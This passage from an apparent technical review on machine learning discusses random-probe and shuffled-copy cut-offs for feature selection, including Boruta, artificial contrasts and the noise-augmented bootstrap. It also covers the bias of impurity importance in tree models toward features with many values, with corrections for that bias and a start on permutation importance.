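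Stoppiglia and colleagues illustrate the method with 15 observations and 10 candidate features. The squared cosines below are invented, but the probabilities are exact for a problem of that size.

| Place n | Squared cosine | Dimensions | P_n | G_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 14 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 13 | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 12 | 29% | 35% |

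At a risk of 10%, the analyst keeps three features, and at 5%, only two. The shrinking number of dimensions raises the P_n of a squared cosine of 0.25 to 6.9%, from the 4.9% it would have had in first place.

The 10% is the chance that one probe would rank among the chosen features. The chance that the chosen features include noise can be much higher. If all 10 candidates were independent Gaussian noise, each would have a 10% chance of a squared cosine so high that a probe would beat it less than 10% of the time. The procedure would therefore have a 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, chance of keeping at least one of them.

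### Why one probe is a weak cut-off

The same problem affects probes that the analyst does add to the data. Suppose that a null feature and k probes are interchangeable, meaning that the importance method does not tend to score any of them above the others. Each of the k + 1 columns is then equally likely to have the highest score, so the null feature outranks the best probe with probability 1/(k + 1). Of 100 null features, about 50 will outrank a single probe, about 5 the best of 19 probes, and about 1 the best of 99.

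The figure of 50 is only an average. If all 101 columns are interchangeable, a single probe is equally likely to land in any position, so anywhere from 0 to 100 null features could rank above it. About one time in five, that number will be below 10 or above 90. When the probe is used as a negative control, finding it in the middle of a long chart of mostly irrelevant features therefore doesn't indicate a fault. The rental example was alarming because bedrooms and bathrooms surely matter to tenants.

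Adding probes also makes the test harder for weak but relevant features to pass. Sinha and colleagues show that if a feature's score is constant and beats a single probe's with probability q, it beats the best of k independent probes with probability q^k. A feature that beats one probe 90% of the time therefore beats the best of five 59% of the time and the best of twenty only 12% of the time.

Averaging the probes, as Feature-engine does, avoids this drawback but doesn't make the cut-off much stricter. With many probes, the average approaches the mean score for noise, and a null feature passes whenever it scores above that mean. How often that happens depends on the units of the score. In a linear regression like the one in the previous section, a probe's coefficient is normally distributed around zero. About 42% of null features would then score above the average on mean absolute SHAP,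 and about 32% would on a squared-error score such as permutation importance on the training data. The choice between these units doesn't affect whether a feature beats the best probe, because that depends only on the order of the scores.

### Redrawing the probes

Most procedures repeat the comparison many times with fresh probes or fresh random seeds. This averages out chance correlations between the probes and the outcome, but it doesn't remove those of the real features. A null feature that happens to correlate with the outcome in this dataset keeps the same correlation every time the analyst redraws the probes.

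The effect of repetition therefore depends on how the analyst reads the results. The table below shows how many of 100 null features are expected to pass. These numbers hold when scores depend only on the data, the analyst draws new probes for each run, and there are a great many runs.

| Probes per run | Beats the best probe in a single run | Beats it in more than half of all runs | Beats it in at least 95% of all runs |
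|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| 19 | 5 | 3.6 | 0.27 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

A null feature that scores higher in importance than a share u of all possible probes beats the best of k probes with probability u^k. To win more than half of the runs, it needs a u^k above one half, which is not much harder than winning a single run. With one probe per run, a majority rule over a thousand repetitions lets through as many null features as a single run. The repetitions make the result stable, so the same null features pass every time, which could easily mislead an analyst.

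In practice, the model's randomness also pulls every null feature's win rate towards 1/(k + 1). With several probes per run, fewer null features should therefore win a majority of runs than the table suggests.

### Artificial contrasts

Tuv and colleagues call their shuffled copies artificial contrasts. Two of them, Tuv and Torkkola, had entered the NIPS 2003 challenge. Their procedure has these steps:

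1. Shuffle a copy of every feature, which doubles the number of columns.
2. Train a small forest of 20 to 50 trees and score all the columns, using rows left out of each tree's training.
3. Record a high percentile of the contrasts' scores, such as the 95th.
4. Repeat with new shuffles. They used 20 repetitions in a 2007 competition.
5. For each real feature, run a paired t-test of its scores against the recorded percentiles, with a Bonferroni correction (a stricter threshold that allows for the number of features).

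The percentile is less sensitive than the maximum to a single contrast that scores high by chance. But the t-test measures whether a feature consistently scores above the percentile, and a null feature can do that by chance. If scores depended only on the data, about 5% of null features would lie above the 95th percentile of the contrasts every time, and no correction to the t-test would remove them.

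The algorithm then removes redundant features. It uses contrasts again to test whether one feature can replace another in the trees' splits and, if so, drops the weaker of the two. Next, it subtracts the selected features' predictions from the outcome and repeats the process on the remainder to find weaker features that the strong ones had hidden. In the 2007 competition, this usually took three or four rounds.

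### Boruta

Boruta, an R package named after a Slavic forest god, has a different aim. Kursa and Rudnicki want to find every relevant feature, including redundant ones, because a biologist studying a cancer needs all the genes involved and not just a sufficient set of markers. Held-out accuracy can't reveal redundant genes, so they compare each feature with shuffled copies, which they call shadows:

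1. Add a shuffled copy of every feature, and at least five shadows in total.
2. Train a random forest. Score each column by its permutation importance, measured as lost accuracy and divided by its standard deviation across trees.
3. Find the highest-scoring shadow and give a hit to every real feature that beats it.
4. Test whether each undecided feature differs significantly from the best shadow. Confirm those that are significantly better, and permanently remove those that are significantly worse.
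5. Discard the shadows, make new ones and repeat until no feature is undecided or the runs reach a set limit.

Boruta first runs three more lenient rounds, comparing features with the fifth, third and second best shadows, because scores fluctuate most when there are many columns. The manual, *Package {Boruta}*, lists three possible verdicts: confirmed, rejected and tentative. The software also stores the maximum, mean and minimum shadow score from each run, so an analyst can see how much the benchmark varied.

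A shadow's score can vary a lot from one forest to the next. After 48 forests, Boruta confirmed nine of the 12 features in an ozone dataset and rejected three. In one of those forests, a shadow scored higher than two of the confirmed features did in any forest. An analyst who had trained only that forest might have discarded both. When Kursa and Rudnicki stopped the procedure early, two features remained tentative, one that the full run had confirmed and one that it had rejected.

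On Madelon, Boruta confirmed 20 features and rejected 480, the correct numbers. This took 51 forests and nearly two hours on the computers of the time. The result fits the calculation above. With 500 shadows, a majority rule should accept fewer than one of 480 null features on average, although the number of shadows falls as Boruta rejects features.

### The noise-augmented bootstrap

Sinha and colleagues use far fewer probes, between one and five in their experiments, and rely on a formal test to make up for it. Their method works like this:

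1. Standardise the real features and add the probes, usually standard normal noise.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample, which is a random selection of rows with replacement, and fit a model to it. They used 150 such samples.
3. In each sample, subtract the highest probe importance from each real feature's importance.
4. For each feature, apply a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the 150 differences. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. A large sum indicates that the feature tends to beat the best probe.
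5. Apply Holm's correction. With 50 features and a 5% level, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/50, the next below 0.05/49, and so on until one fails. With valid p-values, this keeps the chance of even one false selection below 5%.

A null feature beats the best of l probes in a given sample with probability 1/(l + 1), by the argument above. The Wilcoxon test assumes a probability of 1/2. If the bootstrap samples are independent, the test is therefore exact for one probe and conservative for more.

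The 150 samples are not independent, since they all come from the same rows. The method also draws its probes only once, before any resampling, so the chance association of each null feature or probe with the target changes little between samples. A null feature with a stronger chance association than every probe in the full dataset has an advantage in all 150 samples.

Sinha and colleagues' results show that this matters. After shuffling the outcome so that every feature was null, they compared the Wilcoxon test with a sign test, which only counts wins. The sign test appears to be a version that they prove correct for independent samples. With five probes and 150 independent samples, a null feature should win about 25 times, with a standard deviation of less than 5. The counts must have varied much more than that, because the sign test selected at least one feature in 85% of trials on one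 dataset and in all trials on another. The Wilcoxon test selected none, probably because it assumes a win rate of one half, well above the expected one in six.

That slack was not enough to control false selections in their simulations, where 20 of the 50 features affected the outcome. With 1,000 rows, the method selected between 12% and 29% of the 30 irrelevant features, depending on how strongly the features were correlated. That is about four to nine false selections, when Holm's correction should make even one unlikely. Correlation can explain part of this, since an irrelevant feature is associated with the outcome if it is correlated with a relevant one. But the simulations included uncorrelated features, and even the lowest rate is far too high. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strict guarantee of error control for dependent bootstrap samples.

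Boruta did worse in the same setting, with a false selection rate of up to 39%, though a method designed to find every relevant feature will also select features correlated with relevant ones. Knockoffs, which are synthetic copies that preserve correlations (covered in a later section), had the lowest rate, at 3% to 12%. But with 500 rows, the noise-augmented bootstrap found about 65% of the true features, with little change as correlation increased, while the share found by knockoffs fell from 76% to 29%.

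The results on real data are mixed. The method kept 2 of the several hundred features in a dataset on Parkinson's disease and predicted worse than Boruta by all three measures reported. On credit card fraud, it kept 7 of 29 features and achieved an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.619 for the fraudulent class, against 0.585 with all the features. But in later runs that compared types of probe, the selections of 6 and 9 features both scored 0.585, the same as with all the features.

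### How the cut-offs compare

The most useful older comparison, by Huynh-Thu and colleagues, covers eight ways to cut off a ranking, two of which use probes. Their 1Probe method adds a single Gaussian column, redraws it 1,000 times and records how often it outranks each feature. They use that share as the feature's p-value and correct it for the number of features. Their mProbes method, a simplified form of artificial contrasts, adds a shuffled copy of every feature and records how often at least one copy outranks the feature. At a 5% level, a feature must beat all the copies in about 95% of the runs. This is the strict rule in the last column of the table on redrawing.

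On artificial data with known relevant features, mProbes selected almost no irrelevant features but missed some relevant ones that it could have safely included. 1Probe found more of the relevant features but also selected a few more irrelevant ones. One probe is thus a weak cut-off in a single run, but it can work well if the analyst redraws it many times and keeps only the features that outrank it in a high proportion of runs.

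The common practice of choosing the number of features with the lowest cross-validated error did much worse. In one example with 20 relevant features, about 60% of the features it selected were irrelevant. Random forests tolerate noise, so the error curve was nearly flat and its minimum was a poor guide to how many features to keep.

They also applied the methods to gene-expression data from patients, ranking the genes with random forests. The last row shows the average over 50 random shuffles of the patients' labels, so every gene selected there is a false positive.

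| Dataset | Genes | 1Probe | mProbes | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 22,283 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Leukemia | 7,129 | 62 | 63 | 51 |
| Lymphoma 1 | 4,026 | 49 | 18 | 208 |
| Lymphoma 2 | 7,129 | 3 | 0 | 33 |
| Prostate 1 | 4,344 | 54 | 91 | 5 |
| Prostate 2 | 12,600 | 62 | 53 | 67 |
| Prostate 1, shuffled labels | 4,344 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 29.3 |

The first six rows can't show which method is right, because nobody knows which of their genes are relevant. The zeros for the breast cancer data don't prove that every gene is irrelevant. On Prostate 1, Huynh-Thu and colleagues increased the forest from 1,000 trees to 10,000, and the number of selected genes rose from 54 to 444 with 1Probe and from 91 to 215 with mProbes. The larger forest gave steadier scores, so a relevant gene could more easily beat the noise consistently. A feature that fails to beat a probe may therefore beat it in a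 larger forest.

### When null features and probes are not alike

All of these procedures assume that the importance method treats null features and probes alike. Huynh-Thu and colleagues' artificial data satisfied this by design, because the irrelevant features were Gaussian noise like the probe, but features in real datasets vary more.

An analyst can test the assumption by shuffling the outcome, which makes every real feature null, and counting how often a real feature beats the best probe. Sinha and colleagues did this twice on each of two datasets:

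| Probes | Expected rate of wins | Credit card fraud | Airline satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51%, 48% | 28%, 40% |
| 2 | 33% | 26%, 27% | 18%, 27% |
| 3 | 25% | 26%, 28% | 16%, 23% |
| 5 | 17% | 18%, 20% | 12%, 18% |

They attribute the deviations to chance and to mild dependence between bootstrap samples. That seems plausible for the fraud data, but the airline features ranked below a single Gaussian probe much more often than they should have. Passenger surveys consist largely of ratings on short scales, so the tree-based model probably favoured the probe because it has many distinct values.

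A probe with more distinct values than the real features has an advantage that makes the cut-off too strict, so the analyst loses relevant features with few distinct values. The cut-off is too lenient if the probe has fewer distinct values than the real features. In Feature-engine's example, using only the binary probe would have kept all 30 measurements.

Shuffled copies only partly solve the problem, because some procedures compare each feature with copies of other features. Boruta compares every feature with the best of all the shadows, and artificial contrasts use a percentile of all the contrasts. In a dataset with both continuous and binary columns, a method that favours continuous ones will usually give the highest score to a continuous shadow, which a relevant binary feature then has to beat. Boruta reduces this risk by scoring features by their effect on accuracy instead of using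 the default impurity scores. Sinha and colleagues' proof relies on comparing each feature only with shuffled copies of itself. Even this comparison fails for a null feature that is correlated with a relevant one, because shuffling removes the correlation. A later section covers this case.

The same matching is useful when the probe is a negative control. An analyst who sees a Gaussian probe ranked above bedrooms can add a shuffled copy of bedrooms and score the columns again, preferably with several shuffles. If bedrooms consistently scores far above its own copy, the Gaussian probe probably ranked high because it has many distinct values, and bedrooms should stay in the model.

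## Impurity importance in trees and forests

A Gaussian probe tends to outrank a coin-flip probe because of how decision trees choose their splits. A tree starts with all its training rows in one group, called a node. The software considers some or all of the features, tries the possible ways to divide the rows by the value of one feature, and keeps the split that produces the two nodes with the least mixing of classes. It repeats this on each new node until a node contains only one class or has too few rows to divide.

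For classes, the usual measure of mixture is the Gini impurity. If p_j is the share of class j in node t,

I(t) = Σ p_j(1 − p_j).

With two classes this equals 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 when only one class is left. For a numerical outcome such as rent, the variance takes its place. Splitting node t into a left half L and a right half R lowers the impurity by

Δ(t) = I(t) − (n_L/n_t) I(L) − (n_R/n_t) I(R),

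where n_t, n_L and n_R are the numbers of rows. Impurity importance, also called mean decrease in impurity or MDI, adds up these decreases over all the nodes where the tree splits on feature k. It weights each decrease by the node's share of the tree's N training rows:

MDI(k) = Σ (n_t/N) Δ(t).

A forest's score for the feature is the average over its trees.

Suppose a tree is trained on 100 passengers who either survived or died. One of its nodes holds ten of them, and the tree splits that node on a random probe.

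| Group | Rows | Survivors | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node before the split | 10 | 5 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.500 |
| Left half | 4 | 3 | 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375 |
| Right half | 6 | 2 | 2 × 0.333 × 0.667 = 0.444 |

The weighted average impurity of the two child nodes is 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.444 = 0.417, so the split lowers the impurity by 0.083. The parent node holds a tenth of the rows, so the split adds 0.0083 to the probe's score.

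### Why chance splits add up

With two classes, the decrease can also be written as

Δ(t) = 2 (n_L/n_t)(n_R/n_t)(p_L − p_R)²,

where p_L and p_R are the shares of survivors in the two halves. In the example this is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.333)², or 0.083 again. A square is never negative, and this one is zero only if both halves have exactly the same share of survivors. That rarely happens by chance, so nearly every split on a probe raises its score.

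A split unrelated to the outcome lowers the impurity I(t) of a node with n_t rows by I(t)/(n_t − 1) on average. This decrease is larger in small nodes, but it is weighted by n_t/N, so each such split adds about I(t)/N to the probe's score regardless of node size. The score therefore depends mostly on how often the trees split on the probe. A deep tree makes most of its splits near the bottom, where few rows remain and the real features can explain little more of the outcome.

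If a tree grows until every leaf is pure, its importance scores must add up to the impurity at its root. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that this holds even if every feature is noise. A model with no predictive value can therefore have importance scores as large as those of a good model.

Averaging over many trees improves a forest's predictions more than its importance scores. Chance splits raise the prediction for a new passenger in some trees and lower it in others, so their effects partly cancel, but their contributions to the scores can't cancel because they are all positive. Loecher (2020), in the slides for *Unbiased variable importance for random forests*, calls this "explanatory overfitting" and notes that forests rarely overfit in their predictions.

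### Why more distinct values earn more credit

So far the cut has been arbitrary, but a tree searches for the best one. A coin-flip probe allows only one cut, while a continuous probe allows one between every two neighbouring rows. To see the difference with just four passengers, suppose that two survived and the coin came up heads twice.

The coin puts both survivors on the same side in two of the six possible arrangements. The impurity falls by 0.5 in those two and doesn't fall in the other four, so the average decrease is 0.167. The continuous probe puts the rows in a random order and offers three cuts. The middle cut does as well as the coin, lowering the impurity by 0.5 a third of the time. In the other cases, the tree can cut off the row at one end instead, which lowers the impurity by 0.167. The average decrease from the best cut is 0.278.

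If the tree has to choose between the two probes, it will pick the continuous one 67% of the time and the coin 22% of the time, with ties in the remaining 11%. The gap is wider in larger nodes, because the continuous probe has more possible cuts there and the coin still has only one. After the tree splits on the coin, all rows in each branch have the same coin value, so the tree can't split on it again below that point, but it can split on a continuous probe at every level.

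Unordered categorical columns offer even more possible splits, because the tree can put any set of categories on the left. *A regression tree approach to identifying subgroups with differential treatment effects* (2014) counts k − 1 splits for an ordered column with k values and 2^(k−1) − 1 for an unordered one. With ten values, that is 9 splits against 511, and with fifty, 49 against about 563 trillion.

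### Strobl and colleagues' simulations

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) gave the standard demonstration in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. They simulated 120 rows with a two-class outcome and five features: one continuous, and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. In the first study, all five features were noise. Over 1,000 runs, the average impurity importance was much higher for the continuous feature and for those with many categories.

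In their second study, the two-category feature had a strong effect, with a 30% chance of a positive outcome in one category and a 70% chance in the other. Yet the feature's average score was only slightly higher than when it had been noise, and the impurity ranking completely failed to distinguish it from the four noise features.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues trace the bias to the search over cut points and, to a lesser extent, to the bootstrap. Each tree in a standard forest trains on a bootstrap sample, which repeats some rows and omits others. This exaggerates chance associations, particularly for features with many categories and few rows in each. When they tested features that were independent of the outcome for association with it, the p-values were evenly spread in the original samples but shifted towards zero in the bootstrap samples. *Bias in Random Forest Variable Importance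 Measures* (2006), the report version of the study, reports that a larger sample doesn't remove this effect, but drawing rows without replacement does.

### Passengers, apartments and buildings

The scikit-learn example adds two probes to the Titanic data, a continuous one with a different value for every passenger and one with three values. The numerical columns get the highest default scores, and the continuous probe is among the most important features. The three-valued probe scores far lower but still above zero. Permutation importance on held-out passengers is close to zero for both probes.

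When the developers required at least 20 passengers in every leaf, the forest's training accuracy fell from 100% to 81.0% and its held-out accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.2%. The original forest had probably overfitted, though the gain amounts to only about six more correct predictions on held-out passengers. The continuous probe's high rank therefore can't mainly reflect harm to the predictions.

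Loecher tried a similar experiment with fewer real columns. A column of Gaussian noise, labelled as passenger weight, and the passenger ID number both outranked ticket class. When Loecher treated the ID as a category, it ranked first, ahead of sex.

The rental example is harder to explain by leaf size. Parr and colleagues allowed single-row leaves in the forest that predicted rent, where the random column ranked last. They required five rows per leaf in the forest that predicted interest, where it ranked above bedrooms and bathrooms. Smaller leaves should have raised the random column's importance. The column ranked the same in R's forests, so the software isn't the reason either. The difference probably comes from the outcomes being predicted. Size is a strong predictor of rent, so splits on bedrooms and bathrooms add a lot to those columns' importance. Interest in a listing is harder to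 predict, and once a tree has used the few values of those two columns, it splits the remaining variation on columns with many cut points. Price, longitude and latitude also have many cut points, which may have inflated their scores too.

The DataScience+ example varies the number of values a noise column can take. The four noise columns added to the Chicago energy data were a coin flip, two factors (unordered categories) with 10 and 50 levels, and a random decimal. The scores below are total reductions in squared error.

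| Column | Distinct values | Impurity importance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property type | 12 | 1,912,837 | 1 |
| **Noise, 50 levels** | 50 | 1,351,743 | 2 |
| Community area | 49 | 975,308 | 3 |
| **Noise, 10 levels** | 10 | 444,888 | 4 |
| Year built | 145 | 408,452 | 5 |
| Floor area | 2,345 | 405,809 | 6 |
| **Noise, decimal** | 2,583 | 303,707 | 7 |
| Number of buildings | 23 | 68,712 | 8 |
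| **Noise, coin** | 2 | 41,951 | 9 |

Together, the noise columns received 36% of the total. The two noise factors came second and fourth again with each of eight random seeds. The decimal has by far the most distinct values, but it scored lower than the factor with 10 levels, which fits the counts of possible splits: 2,582 cuts along one fixed order are less flexible than free groupings, even of few levels. (The post likens the decimal to a factor with 10 to 20 levels, which its own table contradicts.)

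Surprisingly, the 50-level noise scored higher than community area, which has almost as many levels and some real information. One likely reason is that the noise spread the buildings evenly over its levels, whereas real neighbourhoods vary in size. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) note in *The revival of the Gini importance?* that among columns with the same number of categories, impurity importance favours those with more even frequencies. A fair probe therefore needs to match the frequencies of the levels as well as their number, which is another reason to use a shuffled copy.

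A separate test in the post added one noise factor at a time and averaged its importance score over five forests for each number of levels. The score rose from about 121,000 with 2 levels to 616,000 with 10 and 1,449,000 with 50. The increase per level slowed, but the score showed no sign of reaching a limit.

### Depth, leaf size and encoding

Limiting the depth of the trees, or requiring larger leaves, reduces the credit that noise can collect. Li and colleagues proved a bound for noise features that are independent of each other and of the relevant ones. If a tree has depth at most d and at least m rows in each leaf, the scores of all its noise features together are on average no more than a constant times

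d × log(np)/m,

where n is the number of rows and p the number of features. The bound covers even the tree that gives noise the most credit. Doubling the leaf size halves it. The number of columns matters much less: going from 100 to 10,000 columns in a dataset of 1,000 rows raises it by about 40%. If every feature has a limited number of categories, n drops out of the logarithm, which agrees with the lower scores of noise with few values.

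They checked this with 200 rows and a design like that of Strobl and colleagues. The noise features' scores dropped sharply as the minimum leaf size rose from 1 to 50, and climbed as the maximum depth rose from 1 to 20. But larger leaves can also remove real effects that appear only in small groups. Raising the leaf size or limiting the depth also changes the model, so an analyst who wants to explain a particular deep forest can't use this approach.

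The encoding of categories changes how many cuts a column offers. *Categorical Variable Encoding and Feature Importance Bias with Random Forests* describes a test on 1,000 rows with 31 noise variables that had between 2 and 32 categories. When each variable was coded as a single column of integers, the scores rose with the number of categories. With one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, this bias disappeared. But the test compared individual columns' scores. If these are about equal, summing them into one score per variable brings the bias back, because a 32-category variable then gets about 16 times the score of a two-category one.

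Target encoding, which replaces each category with the average outcome of its training rows, is riskier. *Predicting Early Unplanned Readmission to Critical Care Units Using Machine Learning*, a study of a Chilean hospital, reports impurity importances and advises caution with the features it encoded this way. If an analyst target-encodes a probe made of random categories with many levels, the resulting column contains information about the training outcomes, so a high score for it may reveal a leak in the encoding. To detect such a leak, the analyst has to add the probe before the encoding step.

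### Subtracting the scores of shuffled copies

A corrected score should be zero on average for an independent probe, however many values the probe has and whether or not other features matter. In 2008, Sandri and Zuccolotto proposed one such correction, which estimates the bias and subtracts it. They treated a feature's impurity importance as the sum of its true importance and a bias that depends only on its structure. A shuffled copy has the same structure but no true importance, so its score estimates the bias. Their procedure adds a shuffled copy of every feature, trains a forest, subtracts each copy's score from the original's, and averages the differences over many forests (300 for real data).

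That was too slow for genetic datasets. Nembrini and colleagues do it within a single forest:

1. Before training, draw one random reordering of the rows.
2. At each split, choose the candidates from 2p columns, the p originals and their p reordered copies.
3. If the tree splits on an original, add the decrease to that feature's score. If it splits on a copy, subtract the decrease from the score of the feature it copies.

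In a million simulated datasets, each with 100 rows and ten noise columns of 2 to 30 categories, the corrected scores were symmetric around zero for every column. Their spread increased slightly with the number of categories, so a probe with many values can still score unusually high in a single run. On a dataset of 380,157 genetic markers, computing the corrected scores took about nine minutes, compared with six hours for permutation importance.

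The correction does less well on the Chicago data, where DataScience+ found that the 50-level noise factor still ranked third of nine, above floor area and year built. The other three noise columns scored near zero or below. The software had been set to sort each factor's levels by their average outcome, and it gave a warning that this might bias the correction. This is probably because the sorting uses the original column's chance association with the outcome. The shuffled copy keeps the sorted levels but loses that association, so the two columns no longer have the same bias and subtracting one score from the other doesn't cancel it.

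As with other methods that add many probes, the noise can make the forest less accurate, so Nembrini and colleagues recommend growing a separate forest for prediction.

### Scoring on rows the tree has not seen

Each tree's bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the rows. Computing the impurity decreases on these out-of-bag rows, which had no influence on the tree's splits, hardly helps, because the decrease still depends on a squared difference. Suppose that ten out-of-bag rows reach the example node, and that one of the four on the left and four of the six on the right survived. The difference in survival rate between the halves is now reversed but as large as before, so the probe is again credited with a decrease of 0.083.

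Li and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the formula. Each split on a feature changes the prediction for the rows that pass through it. In the example, the predicted chance of survival rises from 0.5 to 0.75 on the left and falls to 0.333 on the right. Impurity importance equals the average, over the training rows, of this change multiplied by the outcome. The three survivors on the left contribute 0.25 each and the two on the right contribute −0.167 each, so the average over all ten training rows is 0.042. Deaths contribute the same amount, which brings the total to 0.083, the figure from the impurity formula.

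The rewritten formula can give a negative result on new rows. It gives −0.083 for the ten out-of-bag rows that contradict the split, and it would give zero if half of the rows on each side had survived. A probe's lucky and unlucky splits can therefore cancel, as they do in the predictions. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019), by Zhou and Hooker, uses out-of-bag rows differently and shows that features with no predictive power receive zero importance on average.

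This partly answers the open question from the rental example. Computing the score on unseen rows lowers a probe's rank only if the score can fall when a split makes the predictions worse.

Li and colleagues compared the corrections on 1,000 simulated rows with 50 features, where the jth feature had j + 1 distinct values. They drew the five relevant features from the first ten, so most noise features had more distinct values than the relevant ones. The table gives the probability that a relevant feature outranks a noise feature, which would be 0.50 under random guessing. Loecher later repeated the design.

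| Score | Li: leaves of 1 row | Li: leaves of 100 rows | Loecher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Impurity recomputed on out-of-bag rows | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Shuffled copies subtracted | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Li and colleagues' rewritten formula | 0.76 | 0.75 | |
| Zhou and Hooker's correction | 0.72 | 0.75 | |
| Unbiased split selection | 0.65 | 0.70 | |
| Loecher's penalty, zero on average for noise | | | 0.78 |
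| Loecher's penalty, stronger version | | | 0.91 |

With deep trees, ordinary impurity importance ranked noise above a relevant feature almost nine times out of ten, much worse than guessing. In a regression version with a very weak signal, it scored 0.09 with deep trees and only 0.40 with large leaves, so large leaves don't remove the bias.

The best score in the table, 0.91, deserves some suspicion. It comes from the stronger version of Loecher's penalty, which raises a node's impurity when the class shares in the out-of-bag and training rows disagree. *Unbiased variable importance for random forests* (2020), the paper that accompanies the slides, reports that this version gives noise features fairly large negative scores that depend on their number of categories, and treats this as an advantage because it separates signal from noise. But the relevant features in this design always have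 few values, so a method that gives lower scores to features with many values has an advantage unrelated to finding the signal. It could easily do worse than other methods if the relevant features had many values. If the standard is that noise features should average zero importance, the version that scored 0.78 is the better correction.

### Choosing splits without the bias

The corrections so far change the score but leave the trees as they are or make them noisier. Strobl and colleagues instead recommend a forest that chooses the feature and the cut separately. At each node, the software tests every candidate feature for association with the outcome, picks the one with the smallest p-value, and then looks for a cut. The test accounts for the number of categories, so a feature has no advantage from having more possible cuts. Strobl and colleagues also draw each tree's rows without replacement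 to avoid the bootstrap effect.

In their second study, they recorded how often the relevant two-category feature ranked first. They used permutation importance because the new forest doesn't compute Gini impurity. The columns show how far the outcome's probability is from one half.

| | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant feature first, standard forest | 19% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
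| Relevant feature first, unbiased forest | 37% | 73% | 94% | 99% |
| Error on new data, standard forest | 49.5% | 48.2% | 45.1% | 40.3% |
| Error on new data, unbiased forest | 48.8% | 45.8% | 40.2% | 33.8% |
| Lowest possible error | 45% | 40% | 35% | 30% |

When the effect was weakest, the standard forest did no better than picking one of the five features at random. The error rates matter more for interpreting a high-ranked probe. The standard forest predicted worse because it was splitting on noise, so the noise features' high scores partly reflected a real flaw in the model. A correction that only changes the scores would hide that flaw.

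Zhang et al. apply the same idea to boosted trees in *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance*. In boosting, each new tree is trained to correct the remaining errors. Their method uses out-of-bag rows both to choose each split and to measure its gain. Across 60 datasets, their model predicted better on average than the popular boosting packages LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost.

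*Enhanced Survival Trees* (2025) tests GUIDE, an algorithm that also selects the feature by a significance test before it looks for a cut. GUIDE sorts continuous features into four bins for the test. It showed no bias when all features were noise, but it favoured binary features once some features mattered. Most earlier studies had looked only at pure noise. Checking a forest by shuffling the outcome would miss this kind of bias, but adding probes of several types to the real features could reveal it.

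### A study in which the noise ranked low

In *Oblique Predictive Clustering Trees*, Stepišnik and Kocev (2020) doubled the number of features in their datasets by adding random columns, keeping the original share of zeros. They show the resulting scores for six datasets, some with thousands of features. The random columns never scored high, and they conclude that the method's importance scores are meaningful.

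Their trees are oblique, which means that each split uses a weighted sum of features instead of a single one. The importance score doesn't involve impurity. Each split has a fixed amount of credit to give, equal to the share of the training rows that reach it, and divides it among the features in proportion to the size of their weights. This credit comes from the training data and is never negative, just like impurity importance. So the low scores of the noise must have another explanation, and the design offers several:

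- A feature gets one weight per split, and the software standardises the features first. A column with many values therefore has no additional cuts to try.
- The software penalises weights in a way that sets many of them to exactly zero. A noise column has to improve a split by more than the penalty to get any credit.
- The trees consider all the features at every split. In an ordinary random forest, a split may have only noise to choose from.
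- By default, a split must lower the impurity of at least one half by 5%, or the branch ends there.

The last rule probably matters least. In a node of 20 rows, an arbitrary cut on noise lowers the average impurity by about 5%, so the rule can't stop many chance splits in small nodes. The penalty and the competition from real features seem more likely causes. Stepišnik and Kocev also built forests that considered a random subset of features at each split, but these predicted poorly. They suspect that subsets full of irrelevant or mostly empty columns led to useless splits, which ended the branches too early.

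They didn't remove these design choices one at a time or score ordinary trees on the same doubled datasets, so the experiment can't show how much each choice contributed. The comparison with ordinary trees would matter most, because if their impurity importance also ranked the noise low on these six datasets, the result would reflect strong real features rather than a better score. Low scores for individual columns could also add up to a large total when there are thousands of columns, and they report no totals.

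## Permutation and removal importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in 2001, but it treats the model as a sealed box and so works with any model. The steps below follow scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*:

1. Compute the model's score s on a dataset, such as its accuracy or the share of variance it explains.
2. Shuffle column j among the rows, leave the other columns alone, and compute the score again without retraining.
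3. Do this K times, which gives the scores s_(j,1) to s_(j,K).
4. Subtract the average of these scores from s:

i_j = s − (1/K) Σ s_(j,k).

Analysts who work with errors instead of scores measure the rise in error after shuffling, as a difference or a ratio. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling did not change the error. In random forests, the usual version scores each tree on its own out-of-bag rows and averages over the trees. A tree that never splits on the column contributes zero, as *Conditional variable importance for random forests* points out.

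### Why a probe's expected score is zero on held-out data

A probe's values are in random order in the held-out rows, unrelated to the outcome or the other columns. Shuffling puts them in another random order. The model was trained on neither order, so the expected difference between its scores on the two is zero.

This holds however badly the model has overfitted, as in the linear example with a coefficient of 10. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general result, which doesn't require a good model. If a feature is independent of the other features once the outcome is known, and its true permutation importance (the value with unlimited held-out data) isn't zero, the feature must be associated with the outcome. An independent probe meets the independence condition and has no association with the outcome, so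 its true score is zero for every model.

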